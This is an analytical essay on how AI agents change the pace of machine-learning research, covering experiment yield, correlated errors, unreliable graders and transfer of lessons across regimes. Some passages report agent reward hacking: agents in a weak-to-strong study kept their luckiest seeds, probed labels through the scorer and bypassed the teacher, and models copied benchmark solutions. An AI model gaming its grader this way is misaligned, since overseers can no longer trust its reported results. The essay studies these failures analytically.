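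Agent time kept rising in the autumn. According to Infobae, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. The September figure is per human workday, so it is not directly comparable. OpenAI's models improved much more steadily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their gain at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. If the index approximates drift, the field sped up by about 17%, and a similar rise in experiments would have kept the ratio level. OpenAI's data are consistent with a rise that large or much larger, but the index measures model capability, not how quickly research heuristics fail.

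The same September report describes an unplanned test of how scarce compute is. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work dropped from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. The week also shows that a laboratory can keep its compute fully in use and still lose more than half of its feedback on its newest models.

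Researchers' own valuations also suggest that agents speed up research by far less than agent hours have grown. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's headcount. If compute and labor have equal weights and ρ is near 0, losing 30% of compute would slow a team by about 16%, and losing 40% of its people would slow it by about 23%. This would mean that agents make research roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

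The answers also imply that each 1% of compute is worth about 1.4 times as much to a team as each 1% of headcount. In the CES formula, compute would have a weight of about 0.59 instead of one half, and the ceilings would drop from 32 to about 14 at ρ = −0.2 and from 5.7 to about 3.8 at ρ = −0.4. The respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, so these figures mainly show how sensitive the ceilings are to the assumption of equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, which would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

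### How close research is to speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces further gains. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much each extra point on Epoch's index adds to research effort, for which there is almost no evidence. The third is how many points the index rises as efficiency improves, which is about 6.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or 4.5 for each doubling. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold for the second quantity,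 so each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, the gain from using Claude was not clearly above zero, but engineers surveyed for a 2026 Anthropic report said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably an overestimate. Reaching 15% a point would have required roughly a ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, and they stress how uncertain the inputs are.

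A return to research of 1 also implies that research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. As long as that continues, each step forward takes more research than the last. The extra effort increases the number of outcomes per regime if laboratories spend it on more experiments, but not if they spend it on larger ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also list inputs whose shortage could weaken the loop, including human labour, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running agents. A shortage of experiment compute would slow both the supply of outcomes and the field's progress. If human judgement were scarce instead, agents could keep adding outcomes while progress stalled until people decided what to pursue.

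METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared what agents and people spend on labour and experiment compute to speed up the training of NanoGPT. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that people need about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. Agents found their first improvements for less, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and extra spending then brought little progress. The exact point is uncertain because the agents' curve comes from a single run. After such a plateau, more compute produces more outcomes without changing the field, so heuristics stay valid longer but there is little new to learn about that problem.

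Public records of progress show no clear acceleration so far. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) covers the records for NanoGPT and for CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition task. Both include contributions by language models, but neither shows a change in slope like those METR saw in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. METR found this puzzling because in January another team had reported improving the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried, with a simple model and very little spending. The NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 contests use small models, where experiments are cheapest and *a* should be highest. If agents have added many attempts there without steepening the trend, outcomes per unit of change have gone up.

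## How many usable outcomes a batch of experiments yields

Agents working on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun can add attempts much faster than they add lessons. Some attempts nearly repeat others, some get the wrong score, and some yield no lesson until a person has judged them. The number of effective outcomes in a batch is the number of independent, reliable and still relevant outcomes that would provide as much information as the whole batch. If ten times the experiments yield twice the effective outcomes, the laboratory's feedback has only doubled.

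### Similar experiments share their errors

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 filters on the same dataset with the same starting model to learn whether filtering the training text usually helps. If that dataset is unusually messy, almost every filter will look good. Averaging the 1,000 results removes the random error specific to each run but leaves the error they all share.

The correlation *r* measures how strongly two results in the batch tend to err together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If a single result has variance σ², the average of *n* results has variance

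*(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Independent results would have had σ²/*n*, so the batch is worth

*effective outcomes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. At *r* = 0.05, the 1,000 filters are equivalent to about 20 independent tests.

| Experiments | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
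| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

A batch of any size yields at most 1/*r* effective outcomes. At *r* = 0.05, going from 100 experiments to 1,000 adds about three. If the laboratory instead tested 100 filters on each of ten unrelated datasets and models, and the ten groups shared no errors, the same 1,000 runs would yield about 168 effective outcomes.

Shared errors do no harm when the laboratory only wants the best filter for this one dataset, because they raise or lower every score together. They matter for lessons that have to hold elsewhere, such as research heuristics.

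### Runs launched together

A researcher who runs experiments one after another can use each result to choose the next, but loses this advantage by launching them all at once. This loss is called the parallel discount.

A simple search shows how large it can be. Suppose the best value of some setting lies within a known range, and each experiment reveals whether it is above or below the value tried. Ten experiments in sequence, each splitting the remaining range in half, narrow it to one part in 1,024. Ten evenly spaced experiments launched together narrow it to one part in 11. The cost of reaching one part in 1,024 depends on the number of rounds:

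| Rounds | Experiments per round | Total experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

One extra round removes most of the waste. Real research is noisier than this, but agents seem to benefit from a few rounds in a similar way. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 13 long tasks, such as packing shapes and designing a tiny image classifier, and compared three ways to use the same budget, with scores on each task rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One agent working alone averaged 0.47. Four independent agents with a quarter of the budget each averaged 0.54, counting only the best of the four. The third method switched between the two. Four agents worked briefly in parallel, the best one continued alone, and at one-third and two-thirds of the budget four new agents started from its files with empty chat histories.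 This method averaged 0.78.

Cai and colleagues also started eight independent agents from the same point on one task, and all eight stalled at scores between 68 and 100. When the researchers mapped the submissions by how similarly they worked, each agent had mostly stayed in one region, and together the agents covered five. Clearing an agent's chat history without adding parallel agents raised the average on 11 of the tasks from 0.45 to 0.55, so the history is part of what keeps an agent in one region.

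The raw number of experiments scales much better than this. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents completed 18 trials an hour, about 80% of ten times one agent's rate. But more trials do not always bring more progress. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents beat a single agent's best score by 21% on one optimisation task but did not beat it on nanochat.

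Agents can duplicate work even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which two agents that could read each other's notes built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. In one case, an agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have had to reread that note to see it. Stronger coordination can prevent some of this waste. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had agents criticise each other's proposals before running them and keep a list of dead ends. On a nanochat task, the team of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single agent reached in 65.

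### Loops that keep refining one metric

An agent that repeatedly improves a program tends to narrow the kinds of change it tries. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, ran such loops on four small tasks, including training a small language model and tuning a prompt. In each round, a language model proposed a change to the code, and the system ran the new code and kept the change if the score improved. Over 500 rounds, the agent continued to edit different lines, but the number of distinct kinds of change it was proposing fell by 50–70%.

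The scores also became less informative. After 300 rounds, the researchers tested the improved programs on related tasks that the loop had never optimised, and only 38–49% of the gains held up. They ran a control as well, which drew changes at random from a list that the model had written in the first round and so learned nothing from its results. Multiplying each gain by the share that held up gives a rough comparison:

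| Task | Loop, own metric | Loop, independent tests | Random changes, own metric | Random changes, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss reduction) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Prompting (points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

On its own metric, the loop did about twice as well as random changes. On the independent tests it did only 2–23% better, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Most of what the loop learned from 300 rounds of feedback was specific to the metric. The experiments used small models and ran for five minutes each on a single chip, so the numbers may differ at larger scale. But in a longer run of 1,000 rounds, the narrowing got worse.

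A simple fix raised the share of gains that held up from 44% to 79%, with almost no loss on the main metric. The system favoured neglected kinds of change, rejected near-duplicates and occasionally checked an independent test.

However, more varied experiments do not always lead to better scores. Across 324 agent runs in *FML-bench* (2026), how unusual an agent's experiments were had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01). An agent can do well on one task by refining a standard method, but its many variations on that method are less useful for predicting what will work on a different task.

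People can also learn more from a repetitive loop by having it record a forecast before each run. The quadruped-navigation project in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* stores every prediction with its result on a card that nobody can edit, so a failed hypothesis stays on record as a failure.

### Wrong scores

An outcome is only as reliable as its grader, meaning the test, program or person that decides whether the experiment succeeded. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two popular coding benchmarks give an idea of how often graders fail.

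SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and edits the code, and hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Many tests accepted only one implementation. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so correct repairs that used any other name failed.

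That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the sound problems would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that level, a higher score may mean that a model has seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

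OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice as well. In eight months, leading models' scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some tests are so loose that an incomplete repair passes. A separate audit reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

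A laboratory that judges its training experiments with such a benchmark passes these mistakes on to its heuristics. Suppose changes of type A really succeed 60% of the time and changes of type B 40%, and the grader gets 15% of its verdicts wrong at random. Type A will then seem to succeed 57% of the time (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15) and type B 43%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 14. The number of outcomes needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the laboratory needs about twice as many. When success rates are near 50% and a share *w* of the verdicts is wrong,

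*effective outcomes ≈ n × (1 − 2w)²*

| Wrong verdicts | What 100 outcomes are worth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 5% | 81 |
| 15% | 49 |
| 30% | 16 |
| 50% | 0 |

This loss does not simply multiply with the loss from similarity. Random mistakes average out over a large batch, while shared errors do not. Combining the two formulas gives

*effective outcomes = n(1 − 2w)² / (1 + (n − 1)r(1 − 2w)²)*

When *r* = 0.05 and 15% of verdicts are wrong, the number of effective outcomes falls only from 19.6 to 19.2 for the batch of 1,000 filters, but from 6.9 to 4.0 for a batch of ten. A more accurate grader therefore helps a laboratory a lot if it runs small, varied batches, but very little if it runs huge batches of near-copies.

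Grading mistakes that favour one kind of change are worse than random ones, because running more experiments doesn't average them out. If type C works 40% of the time and type D 50%, but the grader also accepts a third of C's failures, C will seem to work 60% of the time. Ten times the data would make the laboratory more confident that C is better. Reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, produces errors like this, because an agent that searches for high scores will find the changes that the grader overrates.

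Agents also produce no result on a meaningful fraction of runs, and researchers often hide this by averaging over only the successful ones, according to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026).

### When people have to judge the results

Software companies already produce more AI-written work than their staff can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

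The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with a written human review therefore grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, not much faster than the number of reviewers. AI reviewers covered much of the rest, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

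If a research laboratory followed the same path and learned only from results that a person had properly examined, its experiments would grow by a factor of 3.1 and its feedback by a factor of 1.7. If its field also changed 3.1 times as fast, the number of outcomes per regime would fall from 1,200 to about 650.

However, the company saw no obvious harm. The share of pull requests it accepted fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of them. Perhaps many of the changes had never needed careful human review. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the figures can miss faults that build up slowly, and that acceptance rates mean little once review has become lenient. Research may depend more on review than code does, because a wrong conclusion does not crash anything and nobody is forced to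 undo it.

Human judgement also takes more time as tasks get longer. METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in the time a skilled person needs. Having people do 100 one-hour tasks once takes 100 hours, while 100 one-week tasks take about two working years, so the human work behind each measurement grows as the models improve. Model use costs more on long runs too. In Cai and colleagues' two longest tasks, a single agent run lasted several days and cost between about $310 and $1,000. Testing three methods five times each on one such task could cost $15,000 and would show only which method did best on that task.

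Open-ended research can leave even less to learn from. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the questions behind two research papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents used hundreds of chip-hours and made a few minor findings of interest, but they settled on weak approaches too early and did not really answer either question. An expert verdict on a whole project contains a lot of information, but this study produced only two.

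### Research that a program can grade

Getting usable outcomes from experiments is much easier when a program can check the answer. For this reason, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

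The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the strong student had four billion. Both were small enough that one training run took under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

*gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)*

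A score of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over, each in an isolated workspace. They could propose ideas, train models, share findings and code, and send predictions to a remote program that returned the score. They reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time that cost about $18,000.

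When the nine agents chose their own approaches, they soon converged on a few, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. Scores rose faster and ended higher when the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction. Giving the agents detailed ideas written in advance worked much worse, because many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice.

The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest run. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. On a mathematics version of the task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it did not need the teacher. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which would remove nearly all the feedback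 that made the agents fast.

The best methods did well on chat data that the agents had not trained on, but less well in settings that differed more from the original one. Of two methods that the researchers tried on mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. When they tried a method from the chat task on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, results improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they set up this test poorly. They also think that agents tend to find tricks that suit a particular dataset and model, which would make the 800 hours of experience a poor guide to problems other than this one.

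They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. People do most of that design before the experiments start, and the grader can then score any number of attempts. As with late results, design time matters most in a fast field, where a grader that takes two months to build is unavailable for half of a four-month regime.

### AI systems as graders

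The best answer to worries about scarce reviewers is probably that if AI can run experiments, it can also judge them, and its judgement should improve as its other abilities do. There is good evidence for this. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, its AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, marked 200 problems as broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each problem, marked 249, and no problem the agents flagged was considered sound by most of the engineers who reviewed it. OpenAI says that finding such flaws used to be too expensive to do at scale.

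Checking can also improve the experiments. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a single coding agent stalled at 1.10 times the performance of a hand-tuned system, however many rounds it ran. Adding agents to review and repair the code raised this to 1.45, and adding another to criticise the proposals raised it to 1.82. On its first use, the repair agent fixed 14 hidden bugs, one of which would have made an eight-chip job run on a single chip for more than ten hours. Even so, the research agent never questioned whether its metric was the right one.

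Improving a grader's accuracy adds only a limited amount of value per outcome. If AI graders cut wrong verdicts from 15% to 5%, 100 outcomes become worth 81 perfectly graded ones instead of 49. The larger gain comes from grading results that nobody would otherwise have looked at, where AI has a big advantage over people.

Adding AI graders helps less than one would expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs on which 100 people had already voted. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

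Better models do not seem to fix this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority verdicts from the original three were more accurate than those from the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%, because adding independent judges helps only if they are also accurate.

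AI reviewers of scientific papers overlap in the same way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, while two human reviewers did so 3.4% of the time. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 82% of the points that only they raised were correct.

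The effect of grading errors on research heuristics depends mostly on whether the grader shares the researcher's errors. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to which ideas the researcher proposes, they act like random errors, and the laboratory can make up for them with more experiments. If the same model, or two similarly trained models, propose and grade the ideas, an idea that wrongly appeals to the researcher will probably appeal to the grader too. The mistakes then favour the researcher's own proposals, and extra experiments reinforce those mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured agreement between judges, so their figures are only indirect evidence of how strong this effect might be.

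An independent check reduces the problem even if the laboratory uses it rarely. In *Beneath the Diff*, one version of the loop ran a separate test every ten rounds and undid recent changes when the two scores diverged. That alone raised the share of gains that held up from 44% to 67%. AI grading therefore restores most of the lost data where running the code settles the question, or where people can check a small sample of the verdicts to estimate the grader's error rate.

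Where only people can supply the right answers, there may be a firm limit on how much an AI grader can help. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of correct answers needed from people, however its bias is corrected. An AI grader only as capable as the agents it grades would then at most double what a laboratory can learn from its experts' time, even if the agents ran a hundred times as many experiments.

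## How far lessons from one regime carry into the next

A laboratory rarely starts a new regime knowing nothing. Developers who stopped using dropout still knew a good deal about learning rates and training text. Outcomes per regime counts only the results collected since the last change of rules, so it understates the evidence available whenever older results still help. A simple correction adds the older results at a discount:

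*usable outcomes = current outcomes + w × past outcomes*

The transfer weight *w* runs from 0, where old results give no information about the present, to 1, where they are as informative as current ones. At *w* = 0.1, ten old outcomes count as much as one current outcome. The earlier calculation of the best window either counted an old outcome fully or dropped it, whereas a weight can count it in part.

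### A new regime with few outcomes of its own

The laboratory whose field speeds up six times while its experiments only triple observes 150 outcomes a month, or 600 in each four-month regime. A week into a new regime it has about 35, enough to estimate a success rate to within about 17 percentage points. It also has 1,200 outcomes from the regime before. If *w* is 0.077, these count as another 92, and the margin falls to about 9 points.

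That weight comes from a guess about how far success rates move between regimes. Averaging 1,200 old results removes their random error but leaves the shift since then, which all of them share. If success rates are near 50% and typically move by δ from one regime to the next, *m* old outcomes are worth

*m / (1 + 4mδ²)*

current ones.

| Typical shift in the success rate | What 1,200 past outcomes are worth | Transfer weight |
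|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 411 | 0.34 |
| 5 points | 92 | 0.077 |
| 10 points | 24 | 0.020 |
| 20 points | 6 | 0.005 |

The weight given to old outcomes depends on how many there are as well as on the size of the shift. At a typical shift of 5 points, an archive from one earlier regime is worth at most 100 current outcomes, so ten times as many old records would add the equivalent of about seven. Records from several earlier regimes are worth somewhat more. If success rates vary independently around a common average, and any two regimes typically differ by 5 points, 1,200 outcomes spread evenly over four regimes are worth about 140 current outcomes. Under the same assumptions, even an unlimited archive is worth no more than 200.

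Old outcomes help most at the start of a regime, when errors are largest. A head start of 92 outcomes lowers the average error from 0.082 to 0.056 over a regime of 600 outcomes, and would lower it from 0.058 to 0.044 over a regime of 1,200. The laboratory still loses accuracy when its outcomes per regime halve, but its error rises by 27% with the head start instead of 41% without it.

### Records from other recipes

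The experiments of Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring a transfer weight in AI research, because their nine environments differ in model, training recipe and goal. In the five where they supplied records from the same environment, the language model ranked untried changes better with the records than without. The gain was smallest where it had the fewest:

| Environment | Records supplied | Ranking score without records | With records |
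|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining a small OLMo3 model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Speeding up a model's answers | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

This is only weak evidence of how accuracy grows with data, because the five tasks also differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues do not show how accuracy changes with the number of records within one environment.

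To test transfer, the researchers held out each of five pretraining recipes in turn as the target. The language model read 244 records from the other four recipes and none from the target, then predicted the effect of 71 changes to the target. The researchers removed those changes and their near-duplicates from the records, so the model could not look up how the same change had done elsewhere. The model also chose three candidates from each pool of 16, and the researchers measured its regret, which is how much better the best candidate in the pool was than the best of the three. The table gives regret in thousandths of a bit per byte.

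| Target recipe | Ranking without records | Ranking with others' records | Regret without records | Regret with others' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3, 100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 4.27 | 2.24 |
| OLMo3, 190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 4.94 | 2.22 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.73 | 2.51 | 1.20 |

Other recipes' records improved the ranking for every target and cut average regret by 52%. Regret rose slightly for Marin, even though its overall ranking improved. A predictor can order a whole list better and still do worse at the top, and only the top matters when choosing what to run. The increase in regret is too small to mean much, because retraining an unchanged reference model with a different random seed typically moved its score by 0.003 to 0.006. The ranking improvements are also uncertain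 for Marin and the larger OLMo3 model, where the 95% intervals include zero.

The records were less useful for predicting the size of each effect. The average error of the predicted gains fell by only about 7%, and it rose for the larger OLMo3 model. The lessons that carried over were mostly about which changes are better than others, which is all a laboratory needs to know to choose its next experiment.

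Another test compared records from the same recipe with an equal number from other recipes. In each of eight rounds on the smaller OLMo3 recipe, the predictor picked three experiments and added their results to its records. Starting with 244 records from the same recipe raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, compared with starting with none. Starting with 244 from the four other recipes raised it by 11.6%, or 73% as much.

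Each extra record usually helps less than the one before, so that does not make *w* equal to 0.73. If the benefit grew with the logarithm of the number of records, about 57 home records would have matched the 244 foreign ones, and *w* would be about 0.23. This was also an easy case for transfer, because one of the four foreign recipes was a larger version of the target.

Even a modest weight is worth using, because predictions cost little compared with experiments. Wang and colleagues paid about $6 to score 16 candidates, around 5% of the cost of running one typical experiment. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built a predictor that takes as input candidate plans and code, along with solutions an agent has already run. Using its predictions, a research agent took roughly 15 hours to reach a score that otherwise took 24 hours.

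### When adoption reverses a lesson

In the Muon case from the first section, a statistical predictor forecast that a change would improve Nanochat, because similar changes had helped other recipes. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse.

The same predictor also did poorly across all the changes it ranked for Nanochat, with a score of −0.17, slightly worse than random order. The best of its three picks fell short of the best candidate by 15.3 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 8.3 for random picks. A laboratory using this predictor would have done better to ignore the records, so their transfer weight was effectively negative.

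The language model reached 0.71 with the same 244 records. It had been told that each gain was relative to that recipe's starting point and instructed to take the target's recipe into account. The transfer weight therefore depends on the learner as well as the records.

Once a laboratory adopts the Muon optimizer, its older records describe experiments that started from a baseline it no longer uses. Good advice spreads fastest, so the records of the largest past gains may be the most misleading to reuse without checking which baseline they were measured against.

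A laboratory can guard against outdated lessons by storing the full starting recipe with every outcome and stating in each lesson the condition under which it held. "Muon helps" is out of date once the laboratory adopts Muon, whereas "Muon helps a recipe that uses an older optimizer" remains true but applies to fewer decisions.

The five recipes differ in design rather than date, so they are only a proxy for a change of regime. All five train small language models, with 100 to 190 million parameters, to predict the next piece of text. The step from pretraining to reasoning models was much larger than the differences among these recipes, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether pretraining records help predict the results of reinforcement learning.

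Their model also scored 0.63 without any records by using general knowledge of published research, which is itself a lesson from the past. That knowledge covered the methods in these recipes, but in a new regime it would not cover methods invented after the model's training ended.

### Predicting later results from earlier ones

Several studies train a predictor on older research and test it on newer research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 pairs of ideas from older conference papers to predict which idea in each pair would do better on a set of benchmarks. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff of June 1, 2024. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same winner with the two ideas in either order, so inconsistent guessing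 scores below 50%.

Training on past outcomes raised GPT-4.1's score on ideas that postdate its cut-off from 51.9% to 77%, with access to older papers in both cases. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right on 64.4%, against 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts and 60% for the best expert on each topic. On 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with its baseline, it was right 21 times. That is promising, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

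The most suggestive result comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model whose knowledge ended in September 2021. Trained on the same 6,000 pairs, it improved only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen, Si and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better partly because its knowledge of research was more recent and partly because it reasons better. If old background knowledge was the problem, training on recent outcomes does little for a model that lacks several years of context. A single comparison between two such different models can't show whether it was.

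A citation-based test covers more models. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period would collect more citations. They trained on 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024 and tested performance on later papers with 904 pairs from 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for models trained on the same pairs but built on base models released at different times.

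| Underlying model | Released | Computer science, training period | Computer science, 2025 | Physics, training period | Physics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | September 2024 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | September 2024 | 82.7 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | August 2025 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 74.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3, 30B | July 2025 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 83.3 |

The newer models were at least as accurate on 2025 papers as on earlier ones, so their learned judgement shows no sign of becoming outdated. The older models lost accuracy, far more in computer science than in physics, which is consistent with judgement becoming outdated sooner in faster-moving fields.

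The difference could also come from more evidence rather than slower change, since the training data had eight times as many pairs from physics as from computer science. The older models also lost 13.7 points in mathematics, which is not known for rapid change, although that test had only 104 pairs and allowed smaller differences in citations.

The newer models may have seen some papers from early 2025 before this training began. To check, Tong and colleagues compared pairs from January to July with pairs from September to December, after both Qwen3 models were public. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% for the larger model and from 80.9% to 80.4% for the smaller. With only 194 pairs in the later group, the data are consistent with either no decay or a loss of several points.

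The same study gives a rough measure of transfer between fields. Training the larger Qwen3 model only on computer science papers raised its accuracy on physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training it on every field raised it to 81.2%. Adding about 645,000 pairs from other fields to the computer science data raised its accuracy on computer science by 0.8 points, from 82.7% to 83.5%. As in the worked example, outcomes from other fields helped when the model had none from the field being tested, and added little when it already had many. Tong and colleagues also found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, which is the assumption behind the weight of 0.23.

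Citations, however, are a poor substitute for experimental results. They measure what other researchers found useful or fashionable, and a judge that predicts them well may still fail to identify which training recipe works.

### Forecasting experiments that nobody has run

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested six models on problems too new for them to have read much about. The models received seven language-processing papers from August and September 2026 and were asked for small follow-up experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had set each model's problem, but these agents chose their own. Before any experiment ran, the agent ranked its five proposals and stated the probability that each result would pass a threshold it had set. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so the study also has outcomes for the rejected ideas.

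Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast that used the success rate from the other papers, so knowledge from before these papers did carry over.

Studying the new material closely did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, made forecasts about as accurate as the agent's, although the agent had also searched the literature and could read the code.

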